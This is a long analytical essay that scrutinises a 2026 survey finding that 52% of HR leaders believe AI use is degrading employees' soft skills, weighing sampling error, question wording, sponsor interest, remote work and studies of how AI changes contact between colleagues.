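The 52% figure measures what HR and learning leaders believe, and the news reports mention no tests of workers. Soft skills may therefore not have declined, even if General Assembly counted its respondents' opinions perfectly. A sceptic would add that people readily believe standards are slipping, and that many of these executives had probably read about AI and skill erosion before the survey.

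One argument for trusting the leaders is that they are better placed than any tester to notice a decline. An HR department sees formal complaints, exit interviews, failed probations and requests from managers who can't get two people to work together. A proper test for decline needs earlier scores, which few companies are likely to have. If soft skills were declining, HR staff would probably hear about it years before a researcher could measure it.

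That is a good reason to listen to the leaders, but they may have little evidence for their opinions. Lagonsin reports that 26% of them find it a major challenge to tell whether staff who complete an AI course have become competent. Leaders who have trouble judging this would also struggle to notice a modest fall in tact across thousands of employees.

The near-even split is also a reason to doubt that leaders can tell whether soft skills are declining. Suppose skills either are or are not declining at large firms generally, and each leader independently gets the answer right 70% of the time. Then about 70% should report a decline if there is one, and about 30% if there isn't. The actual figure, 52%, is closer to the 50% expected from guessing. This judgment is too harsh if leaders were describing their own firms, since skills could be declining at half of the firms and holding up at the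 rest, or if many of the other 48% had no opinion.

### Sampling error and who chose to answer

If General Assembly had drawn its 510 respondents at random from all such leaders, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 510) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The range therefore runs from about 47.7% to 56.3%. If a pollster repeated the survey many times and worked out a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. This one includes 50%, so "more than half" is true of the respondents but uncertain for the profession. For a single country the result would be much rougher. With 85 respondents in each of the six, the margin would be nearly 11 points.

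A true figure of either 48% or 56% would still mean that about half of leaders hold this view. A bigger problem is that the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. Companies that survey business people often use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys and choose which ones to complete. It is unclear from the news reports whether General Assembly used such a panel for this survey. General Assembly said in an earlier report, *The state of AI-adoption*, that it had worked with survey specialists such as Wakefield Research.

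Suppose only 40% of leaders think AI use degrades soft skills, but they are 1.6 times as likely as other leaders to complete a survey about AI and training. They would then make up 52% of respondents. With 51,000 respondents instead of 510, the margin of error would shrink to less than half a point, but the result would still be 12 points too high.

General Assembly weighted the results of one of its 2025 surveys to represent the overall population, according to HRTech Cube's *AI Upskilling Rises Among Executives, But Gaps Still Persist*. Weighting can correct a sample with too many Americans or too few small firms, but it can't correct for worried people being more likely to answer, because nobody knows how many people are worried. The bias could also run the other way. People who answer online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology, and General Assembly's customers have presumably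 decided that AI is worth learning. Either group might be less worried than the average HR executive.

### The effect of asking people to agree

If General Assembly asked leaders whether they agreed that AI use is degrading soft skills, the question format alone may have raised the share who agreed by several percentage points. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

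Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured people's tendency to agree with statements in experiments described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and asked another random group whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with the second. Nobody can consistently hold both views, so the two figures should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to about 117%, which means that at least about 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

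If that excess is split evenly, each figure was about 8 points too high. The same correction would lower General Assembly's 52% to about 44%. The true correction is probably smaller, because acquiescence tends to be weaker among educated people, and HR executives have firmer views on training than most people have on the causes of crime. If leaders ticked items on a list, no such correction would apply, because people tend to skip listed items they would have agreed with if asked directly. General Assembly could measure this effect by asking half of its next sample whether AI use is *improving* these skills. If 45% agreed with that too, the 52% would be very weak evidence of a decline.

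### What the sponsor and the respondents stand to gain

General Assembly sells training, so it gains when employers believe that their staff need it. It had also concluded that soft skills were declining before it ran the 2026 survey. *The state of AI-adoption*, its earlier report, blames the decline on an "overemphasis on technology". The figures beside that claim show which soft skills hiring managers rank highest, led by strategic thinking at 17%, but don't compare anyone's skills at two points in time. The report ends with a catalogue of General Assembly's courses.

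However, nearly all the courses in that catalogue are about AI, and a company that sells AI training has some reason to avoid saying that AI makes staff worse at their jobs. That message suits General Assembly better if customers want AI and soft-skills training together, as its chief executive says they increasingly do.

None of this implies that General Assembly invented the result or that the leaders didn't mean what they said. The company has published figures that don't help it. In the 2026 survey, off-the-shelf training from outside suppliers was the option leaders were most likely to give less priority, though only 15% expected to do so. A sponsor's interest matters more before and after the fieldwork, when the company chooses which questions to ask, how to word them and which answer to put at the top of the press release. That is a reason to want to see the questionnaire and to give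 the prominence of the 52% less weight than the number itself. The similar results from IBM and BCG are also less reassuring because both companies sell advice on adopting AI.

The respondents have a less obvious interest of their own. AI can now draft a course in minutes, so learning departments have to explain why they are still needed. Tilo describes a study by RedThread Research in which leaders outside one company's learning department were already building their own courses with AI. RedThread's co-founder, Dani Johnson, said that if the value of learning and development "is the stuff AI can copy now, the function has a problem". Protecting human skills from AI would give these departments a strong justification, so the belief that AI endangers those skills may be convenient for learning leaders, even if they hold it sincerely.

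### Why people see decline where there may be none

Psychologists have found that people report decline whether or not there is good evidence for it. The largest study, by Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), combined old opinion polls with new surveys about morality, covering about 12.5 million people. The American polls went back to 1949 and included 177 questions about morality. On 84% of these questions, most respondents said that morality was declining. People in at least 60 countries believed the same.

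To test whether morality had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert compared answers to questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over decades, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before. A decline should have made the answers worse over time, but they barely changed. Harvard University's (2023) account of the study describes kindness, honesty and civility as stable or perhaps even increasing in recent decades.

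The proposed explanation is that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. In one of the surveys, Americans said in 2020 that people in general were less kind, honest and nice than in 2005, but that the people they knew personally had improved.

An HR executive at a large firm is in a similar position. Colleagues who settle a quarrel themselves don't report it to HR, but those who can't may file a complaint. Leaders are worth listening to because they have a broad view of the firm, but the conflicts they hear about are mostly the ones employees couldn't resolve. They also don't know most of the employees they are judging, and the study found that people gave the gloomiest answers about those they didn't know.

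Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* questions whether the study's data show an illusion at all. One problem is that people may judge the present by present standards. If everyone became ruder, people might expect less and still say that others treated them with respect. The same problem affects any attempt to track soft skills through managers' ratings rather than a fixed test, because managers' standards can slip as their staff's skills decline.

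Research on how adults see the young is more relevant to the workplace. In *Kids these days* (2019), John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler reported five studies of 3,458 American adults. On average, the adults thought that children had become less respectful, less intelligent and less fond of reading. But people who scored higher on intelligence were especially likely to think that children had become less intelligent, and well-read people were especially likely to think that children enjoyed reading less. If the adults had been observing a real decline, their own scores should have made little difference. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* explains that people project their present selves onto the past. A keen reader, for example, remembers the children of her youth as keen readers, so today's children seem to her to enjoy reading less.

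Protzko and Schooler didn't ask about communication or conflict resolution. If the pattern holds for those skills, senior HR people should be especially prone to it, because many of them presumably got their jobs by being good with people. A 50-year-old director who handles an angry colleague gracefully may have forgotten how she handled one at 23.

People also like to have something to blame, often new technology. In a later paper, Protzko and Schooler recall that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, a complaint hardly anyone makes about books now. They found that people who grew up with a technology are less inclined to think it corrupts the young. Today's HR leaders all started their careers without generative AI. But a predictable complaint can still be true. Socrates may have had a point, since people who can write things down probably do memorise less.

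The studies make the 52% weaker evidence of a decline, but they don't show that soft skills are holding up. If about half of leaders would report a decline in any year, whether or not one had occurred, we can learn little from the 2026 figure about what has happened since AI arrived.

### General Assembly's own earlier surveys

General Assembly asked company leaders in the US and the UK about entry-level employees in October 2024 and again in September 2025. The results come from its *Entry-level workers still seen as unprepared* (2025), except for the last row, which comes from its *Leaders are gaining ground on AI skills* (2025).

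| Leaders' answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employees are very or completely prepared for their jobs | 12% | 22% |
| They are more prepared than those of five years ago | 11% | 15% |
| They are less prepared than those of five years ago | 54% | 53% |
| Weak soft skills are to blame for their being unprepared | 50% | 56% |
| The leader's own team uses AI tools regularly | 48% | 75% |

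In a year when AI use rose sharply, the share of leaders who thought new staff well prepared nearly doubled. With 651 leaders across the two surveys, chance alone could change that share by roughly 6 points, but it rose by 10. A shift in the mix of countries can't explain all of the rise either. British leaders were far more positive than American ones in 2025 (42% against 18%), but even the American figure was well above the 12% of the year before.

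The evidence for the 6-point rise in leaders blaming soft skills is weaker, because the margin of error on a change between these two samples is almost 8 points for figures near 50%. The rise may be real, but it could also be due to chance. General Assembly nevertheless announced that the "soft skills gap widens", and its chief learning officer, Jeffrey Bergin, said that the soft skills crisis was intensifying, as Whiteboard Advisors reported.

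The answers to the question about five years ago hardly changed. In 2024, when fewer than half of leaders said that their teams used AI regularly, slightly more than half already thought that new staff were worse than their predecessors. If AI were the main reason, that share should have grown as AI spread. It may have grown a little, since samples of this size could miss a rise of several points. The two figures, 54% and 53%, are also close to the 52% of 2026. The questions and respondents were different, so this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if, at any given time, about half of business leaders think that workers are getting worse.

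Like the 52%, the rise from 12% to 22% reflects leaders' opinions, so it doesn't prove that young workers improved. Leaders also became more likely to say that their companies gave new staff adequate training (80%, up from 67%), so some may have been judging their own work favorably. Among ordinary workers, the share who thought entry-level staff were well prepared barely changed, from 39% to 38%. In 2025, 58% of Gen Z workers thought so, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Gen Z workers were partly rating themselves, but the 46-point gap is large enough that the rater's age may affect any judgment of young workers, including those made by HR leaders, who are rarely in their twenties.

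The earlier surveys also suggest that leaders at large firms complain more. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, 64% of leaders blamed soft skills, compared with 41% at small companies. The 2026 survey covered only large firms, so its 52% may be higher than a survey of all employers would have found.

### Remote work and the pandemic

Even if the leaders are right that soft skills have got worse, they could be wrong about the cause. Generative AI reached offices soon after the pandemic had emptied them, so an executive who compares the recruits of 2026 with those of 2019 is looking at the effects of both.

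People who train young workers often mention the pandemic. In *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* (Lin, 2026), Sarah Gershman, who runs a company that trains executives to speak, says that many young people spent formative years communicating through screens and had fewer chances to read body language. Steve Pemberton of the HR research firm Seramount thinks that those who began their careers remotely missed chances to hear a colleague explain a delay to a client or watch a manager deal with a complaint. Lin also cites a 2024 Harris Poll in which 78% of Gen Z employees said that some soft skills can only really be learned by watching experienced colleagues over time. These are also opinions, and they are no better as evidence than those of the leaders General Assembly surveyed.

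There is firmer evidence that distance reduces what colleagues teach each other. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), the economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. While the offices were open, engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more online feedback on their code than engineers with teammates in the other building. Most of that advantage disappeared when the pandemic closed the offices and everybody worked from home, so it is unlikely that the engineers who sat with their team got more feedback simply because of who they were.

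Emanuel and colleagues measured comments on code, not soft skills such as conflict resolution, but their data show workers losing contact with coworkers well before ChatGPT came out, for a reason unrelated to AI. The lost-practice argument therefore applies to remote work at least as well as it does to AI. A junior in an office in 2026 can use a chatbot all morning and still overhear a good deal, unlike a junior at home in 2021, who couldn't overhear anyone.

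If remote work weakened soft skills, they should be weakest among people who started their careers at home, and should recover as those people spend time in offices. If AI is responsible, skills should be falling among heavy users who have always worked in an office, including those in their forties. The published results of the General Assembly survey don't separate these groups. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since someone who works from home has no colleague at the next desk to ask and so has more reason to ask a chatbot. Gershman thinks AI may compound the problem, because people who rely on it to write their remarks may find those remarks harder to deliver.

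### Bad work from people who could do better

Leaders may also be seeing a real fall in the quality of what people send each other and mistaking it for a fall in ability. In 2025 BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", the polished but empty AI output that Bardak also describes. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that 40% of respondents said they had received it in the previous month.

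About half of the people who received it saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 37% saw the sender as less intelligent. A bad memo is weak evidence for these judgments. A manager who could have written a clear message in twenty minutes may have spent two minutes on an AI draft because she had six more to send. Her colleagues can't tell from the draft whether she can still write well herself.

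If enough of those colleagues complain, HR will hear that people in the company no longer know how to communicate. The complaint would be accurate about the messages. It would also fit General Assembly's question, because AI use would have made communication worse. An executive could therefore answer "yes, AI is degrading communication skills" even if no one had lost a skill.

For the company, the difference affects what to do next. If people can write well and don't bother, a manager can send the memo back, and a course on communication would mostly waste their time. If they have lost the ability, sending the memo back will only produce another bad one. Asking a few of them to write something without AI would show which is true. (Years of careless work could eventually weaken the skill as well, so the first problem may turn into the second.)

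The workslop survey has similar weaknesses. BetterUp, which helped run it, sells coaching and so may have a commercial interest in the results. Respondents reported their opinions of colleagues and had to guess which documents came from AI, so people may have written some of the bad memos without it.

### How many workers use AI enough to be affected

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), published by the polling firm Gallup, reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. The other 47% used it less often or never, so AI could have harmed their soft skills only indirectly, for instance if colleagues who use it stopped coming to them with questions.

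Frequent AI users are the ones at risk of losing soft skills, since someone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year hasn't lost much practice. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 30% of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter, including 15% who used it daily. Erosion is therefore plausible for roughly 15% to 30% of employees, depending on how much use it takes.

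Even workers who use generative AI may not use it for very long. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports national tracker estimates that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend roughly 14% of their working time with it, or about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Some of that time goes to code and spreadsheets, which gave workers little practice in dealing with people even before AI.

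A small group of workers uses AI much more than the average. In a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, 9% of workers said AI saves them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). Workers aged 25 to 44 were more likely to report saving time than younger workers. Time saved is not the same as time spent using AI, but this pattern does not fit well with the idea that AI explains why the youngest staff in particular seem to lack soft skills.

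Executives could not detect a decline on this scale by listening to complaints. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily had lost a tenth of their soft skills, by some reasonable measure, and nobody else had lost any, the average across the workforce would have fallen by about 1.6%.

However, the leaders in General Assembly's survey work at large firms, where AI use is probably well above the national average, because the Gallup figures include workers such as shelf stackers and bus drivers. Three-quarters of the company leaders General Assembly surveyed in 2025 said their teams used AI regularly. If half of a firm's staff use AI daily and lose a tenth of their skill, average skill at the firm falls by 5%, which leaders might just notice, at least in the departments that use AI most.

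The 52% could therefore be right about a minority of workers at firms that adopted AI early but wrong about workers in general. Many large firms have software that records who uses the tools, so they could check by comparing heavy users with light users. Neither Lagonsin nor Tilo mentions any leader who has done this.

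## Whether workers who use AI deal with colleagues less

The lost-practice argument depends on AI reducing how often workers deal with each other. In surveys, most workers say it does. Records of what office workers do mostly show that contact has held steady or grown, though a large study of programmers found that it fell steeply.

### What workers report

BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, which ran the 2025 workslop survey, surveyed just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in 2026. Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and three colleagues published the results that October in the *Harvard Business Review*, as *Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues*. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% said that AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information, 37% said that it takes the place of a routine conversation or check-in,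 and 49% said that teammates come to them less often because those teammates go to AI first.

For soft skills, the 37% matters more than the 83%. A worker who asks a chatbot where last year's budget is loses very little practice in dealing with people, but in a routine check-in she might learn that a colleague is annoyed with her. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues, so for most of the 83%, AI presumably replaces a teammate only some of the time.

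The 49% figure is less reliable, because these respondents were explaining other people's behaviour. A worker may notice that colleagues ask her fewer questions, but she has to guess why, and they may just have learned the job. Still, SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore." He is getting less practice at explaining things, even if he rarely uses AI himself.

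MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) collects several similar surveys. MyIQ, which sells cognitive tests, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions. Of the regular AI users, 74% said they now ask a chatbot things they used to ask coworkers, and 48% said spontaneous conversations had become rarer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, surveyed and interviewed its own engineers and researchers in 2025. It reported that they now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues, but about half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how their team works together.

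The results of a survey by Clutch, a marketplace for business services, are harder to interpret. Of 669 American workers who use AI regularly, 57% said AI had created silos on their teams, but 90% said they collaborate with coworkers as much as before or more, so at least 47% said both. Perhaps they meant that their own habits were fine and other people's weren't, or perhaps some of them agreed with whatever they read, as people in surveys tend to. About three-quarters (76%) also said that embarrassment had led them, on at least one occasion, to take a question about work to AI instead of a person, so some of the questions that workers now ask AI would never have reached a colleague.

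A much larger 2025 study of trust in AI, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. The blog post *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* reports that 50% of employees in the study said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. The post doesn't give the wording of the question, which affects what the figure means. A worker who once had a chatbot check a formula that a colleague would otherwise have checked could truthfully say yes, even if the two still talk every day. It is also unclear whether the 50% is a share of all employees or only of those who use AI.

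All these figures cover only the dealings with colleagues that AI replaced, not any that it added. Someone who asks her colleagues fewer questions but goes to more meetings would still be counted in the 50%, the 74% and the 83%.

### Whether AI use or low trust came first

Niederhoffer and colleagues also found that people who turned to AI more often instead of a teammate reported less trust and worse coordination. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, puts the difference at 20% or more and describes it as a drop that follows when people start asking AI, but a survey that questions people only once can't show a drop. The passage Werdmuller quotes from the article is worded more cautiously, with trust and coordination described only as having "seemed to erode".

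AI use could lower trust between colleagues. When a worker asks a colleague for help, she learns whether he is reliable and he learns what she is working on, which makes it easier for them to divide up the next job. If she asks a chatbot instead, she and her colleague don't learn these things about each other.

But low trust could also come first and lead to heavy AI use. In a commentary on Werdmuller's post, Downes (2026) recalls that when a manager suggested a colleague help with some coding, the response was "Just use Claude." Somebody with colleagues like that would report both. SmarterArticles cites a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which the most common reason for turning to AI over a colleague was that it is available around the clock (42%). One would expect this answer if colleagues are often hard to reach.

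A gap of this size could appear even if AI had no effect on trust. Suppose 50 of 100 workers are in teams where everyone is too busy to help, and they rate trust at 3 out of 5. The other 50 are in friendlier teams and rate it at 4.5. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second rely on AI, the average rating is 3.3 among those who rely on AI and 4.2 among those who don't. The first average is 21% lower entirely because of which teams people were in.

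Other things could produce the same pattern. Someone who works from home may both use chatbots more and trust her team less, and someone who is fed up with her job may give gloomy answers to every question about it.

Cisco, the networking company, found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than its intermittent users did, according to *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026). This is a second example of the correlation, and it also doesn't show whether the AI use or the lower trust came first. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same teams over time or, better, decide at random who gets AI.

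### An experiment on asking for help

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) varied AI use experimentally in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, though only in imaginary situations. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers and had nearly all of them read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day. In eight, the worker used AI for part of the job, and in two she did it without AI. After each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Since each person judged both kinds of scenario, the result can't be due to AI users being shyer or having worse colleagues.

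On average, AI use lowered willingness to seek help by 0.24 points. The size of the fall depended on the task.

| Task in the scenario | Change when the worker used AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | −0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 | Yes |
| Getting reassurance | −0.17 | No |
| Finding information | −0.12 | No |

Finding information comes last in Chow and colleagues' study, but 83% of BetterUp's respondents said that AI replaces a teammate for that task. The results probably differ because the studies make different comparisons. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios without AI, the worker already looked things up herself, so using AI would replace few questions to colleagues.

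The fall in brainstorming with colleagues is more worrying for soft skills, because people who brainstorm together have to tell each other politely that some of their ideas are bad. One participant expected better results from AI than from coworkers, and anyone who expects that has little reason to brainstorm with coworkers.

It made no significant difference whether AI assisted the worker or did the whole task. So even a worker who uses AI only to polish an email may not ask a colleague about it, because once the email is good enough, she no longer needs help. But willingness to seek help was about 0.31 points lower when workers used AI privately than when they used it in a workspace their colleagues could see. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried.

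The main weakness is that participants said what they would do in a made-up office, and a difference of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale may not mean that anyone would act differently in a real one. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who use AI at least a few times a week and don't distrust it. More sceptical workers might check AI's answers with a colleague more often.

### Records from a Copilot rollout

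The best evidence on behaviour in offices comes from Rizzo (2026), *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks Among Knowledge Workers*. It uses automatically collected records of more than 12,000 knowledge workers over 13 months, during which they gained access to Microsoft Copilot in stages. Contrary to what the surveys suggest, workers who used Copilot spent more time collaborating and dealt with more colleagues. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

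One of the study's two methods is a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Group A gets Copilot in April and group B in September. In March, people in group A spend an average of 15 hours a week on meetings, calls and messages, and people in group B spend 13.
2. In July, when only group A has Copilot, the averages are 17 and 14 hours.
3. Group A's average has risen by two hours and group B's by one. Group B shows what would have happened without Copilot, so the estimated effect is one hour a week.
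4. The researcher repeats this for each later group, comparing it with people who are still waiting, and averages the results.

Because the comparison uses changes rather than levels, it doesn't matter if group A always had more meetings. Using group B as the benchmark removes the effect of anything that touched everybody, such as a busy season.

The method gives the wrong answer if group A's collaboration was going to grow faster anyway. A company might well give Copilot first to a department that is about to launch a product. People may also use Copilot more in weeks when they have more meetings, which would make it look as if Copilot caused the meetings. Rizzo's second method is meant to deal with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much a person uses Copilot but has no other connection with how much she collaborates. In a rollout, the date she got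 access is a natural candidate. The date isn't a perfect instrument, because new software brings training sessions and messages asking how it works, which also count as collaboration.

There is a less obvious problem, which is that every conversation involves two people. Suppose a junior with Copilot stops asking questions of a senior colleague who doesn't have it yet. Both of them lose the same half hour, so a comparison between them shows no effect. The method is therefore bad at detecting the very loss that workers describe. (It can also err the other way. If the junior messages the senior *more*, both of their totals go up and the comparison misses that as well.)

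Rizzo also found that users' networks became less clustered, meaning a worker's contacts were less likely to be in contact with each other. That tends to happen when someone starts dealing with people in other departments. Users also concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues with whom they already had strong ties. To see how both can happen at once, suppose a worker spends six of her ten hours of contact with three close colleagues and divides the other four among seven people, at about 34 minutes each. A year later she has eleven hours of contact. She spends eight with the same three colleagues and divides the other three among ten people, at 18 minutes each.

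Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, made a similar comparison using Microsoft 365 records from several large international companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or roughly once per working day, communication activity rose by 7.1%, while activity such as writing in Word rose by 21.2%. If the two had been equal at first, communication would have fallen from 50% to about 47% of the total. These workers communicated more, but solitary work made up a larger share of their activity, so they could reasonably have described themselves as working alone more.

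### Trials that gave AI to some workers at random

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, describes a six-month trial in which a random half of the workers got Copilot in their email, documents and meetings. Random assignment avoids the worry that AI went first to the busiest people. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email* summarises the 2026 version, which covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the trial, workers offered Copilot, including those who didn't use it, averaged 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than the other workers, or 12% less. The 80% who used it spent about two hours less, or 17%.

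*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a Microsoft paper on the early rollout, reports that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster, so the time they saved did not come from ignoring people. The paper also hypothesizes that AI transcripts and summaries could make meetings more effective, and that workers might be as likely to move more work into meetings as to cut back on them.

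Workers in this trial dealt with as many email conversations as before, which could be cited as evidence that AI leaves contact intact. But the lost-practice argument is about what a worker does within a conversation. If she used to spend ten minutes deciding how to answer an irritable client and now spends three approving a draft, she has lost seven minutes of practice, even though the number of conversations is the same. The trial doesn't show how much of the 1.4 hours was practice of this kind. Workers surely spent some of it skimming long threads that had little to do with them, which taught them nothing about people.

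The trial also took place when few people had Copilot. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had no close coworker with access. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot mainly changed things a worker could change alone, such as time spent on email, rather than things that required coordination. A team might cancel a weekly meeting if everyone on it had Copilot, but one worker can't do that alone. A smaller drawback is that some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

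A smaller trial found that AI increased contact between colleagues. INSEAD, a business school, describes a field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some of them, chosen at random, got an AI assistant with access to the firm's knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's collaboration network. The researchers suggest that AI gave them more time for colleagues and made them more useful to ask. The second effect may disappear once everyone has the assistant, because employees would no longer need to go through colleagues to benefit from it.

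### When AI replaces the teammate

In the trials above, workers still had colleagues and could choose how much to talk to them. Two other experiments had people work with or without a human partner.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Karim Lakhani and colleagues describe an experiment at Procter & Gamble. According to HCL Review's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Teammate*, 776 professionals took part. They developed new product ideas either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without AI, and judges scored the proposals. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher, according to the 2025 working paper.

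So a person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI barely raised the average. The researchers decided who worked with whom, so this doesn't show that AI users avoid colleagues. But it shows why an employer might stop putting people in pairs, which would remove far more practice with people than a chatbot that answers an occasional question. One good reason to keep the pairs is that those with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Participants also reported more positive feelings when they worked with AI. That might make someone less inclined to look for company, though it doesn't make up for lost practice with people.

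Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either a human or an AI partner and recorded every message. In the first version of the paper, having an AI partner increased communication by 137% and output per worker by 60%. People with an AI partner sent 23% fewer social messages, which keep a working relationship pleasant without helping to complete the task.

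The 137% figure shows that message counts can be a misleading measure of how much people deal with colleagues. The people who communicated most had no human teammate and were presumably giving the software instructions. Writing clear instructions is a skill that may carry over to briefing a colleague, but an AI partner doesn't take offence when the instructions are rude. If more work came to resemble the AI pairs in this experiment, people could write far more messages but get less practice at being considerate.

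### Programmers who stopped asking each other

A study of developers on GitHub, a site where people write software together, comes closest to what BetterUp's respondents describe. Researchers followed 187,000 developers before and after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became available. *The hidden cost of AI efficiency*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that time spent coding rose by more than 12%, project management fell by almost 25%, and collaboration between developers fell by almost 80%. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, explains that developers took their problems and questions to Copilot instead of to their peers.

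The figure needs some caution. MindLounge notes that two of the researchers worked at Microsoft and GitHub and that the projects studied were open source. Such projects are quite unlike an office, since many contributors are volunteers who have never met and no manager puts them in a weekly meeting. They get in touch mostly when they need something, so they have little reason to talk if AI supplies it.

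That difference may explain a lot, because much of the contact in a company is compulsory. Somebody has to approve the budget, and the client expects a call. AI doesn't remove those obligations. It can most easily remove the contact that people choose, which is nearly all the contact on GitHub.

Habit may also keep existing teams working together. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that, as language models spread, fewer researchers in a team took part in the same activities. The change was larger in new teams, while established ones mostly carried on as before. The data don't establish that AI was the cause. But if offices behave the same way, a thirteen-month study of existing colleagues would miss much of the effect, because new teams, rather than existing ones, will organise themselves around the tools.

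### Fewer questions, more meetings

The surveys and the office records probably describe different kinds of contact. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *ИИ влияет на взаимную поддержку в коллективе* (2026) ("AI affects mutual support in the workplace"), reports data from the analytics platform Happily.ai that are consistent with both. At companies that are actively adopting AI, departments work together better than before, but employees find it harder to ask each other for help.

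Suppose a worker used to ask colleagues ten five-minute questions a week and now asks AI instead. She also has one more hour-long meeting each week, because someone has to approve the reports she can now produce so quickly. She will say in a survey that she asks colleagues much less, but her total contact with them has risen by ten minutes a week. If she used to ask her questions in person, where no software recorded them, the records will show an increase of an hour.

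The second premise of the lost-practice argument therefore seems to be right about small requests for help but wrong, so far, about total contact in offices. Whether that is bad for soft skills depends on which kind of contact teaches more, and time spent is a poor measure of that. Most people in an hour-long meeting of twelve may practise almost no soft skills, while a five-minute question to a busy colleague takes some courage and a sense of timing. But an analyst learns more from a meeting in which she has to defend her figures to a hostile sales team than from many questions about spreadsheets.

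Rizzo's finding about strong ties also matters here, because people need less tact with a colleague they have known for six years than with somebody they have just met. Shifting time towards trusted colleagues could therefore reduce workers' practice at soft skills, even as their total hours with colleagues rise. The wider networks could increase it. A worker who starts dealing with the legal department has to explain herself to people who don't share her assumptions, which is good practice if the contact goes beyond being copied in on emails.

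Averages could also hide what happens to new staff. In a workforce of 12,000, a few hundred new recruits could lose half of their contact with senior staff while the overall average rose. Someone in her first month has no trusted colleagues yet, and the people who might have become that are spending more of their time with each other. In the Clutch survey, 76% worried that newer employees are missing out on learning from colleagues, and one in three had noticed less mentoring.

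## Whether skills weaken when AI writes and advises

A worker could get worse at writing to her colleagues if AI chose all her words, or better if she learned from what it wrote, regardless of how often she saw them. To find out which happens, researchers have to test her without AI. In such tests, people who had used AI for writing or customer service generally did better than those who hadn't. Programmers who had used it while learning something new did worse, and studies of doctors have had conflicting results.

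### Designing a fair test

To judge how ordinary AI use affects a skill, researchers need to test people without AI and compare the results with their earlier scores and with a comparison group. In the best experiments, researchers also decide at random who may use AI, since people who choose to use it may already be better or worse at the task. They then test everyone without AI twice, immediately and again later, because on the first test people may just be repeating phrases they saw ten minutes earlier.

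Comparing what the same person does with and without AI isn't enough to show whether AI weakens their skills. A pilot analysis in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could have existed without AI.

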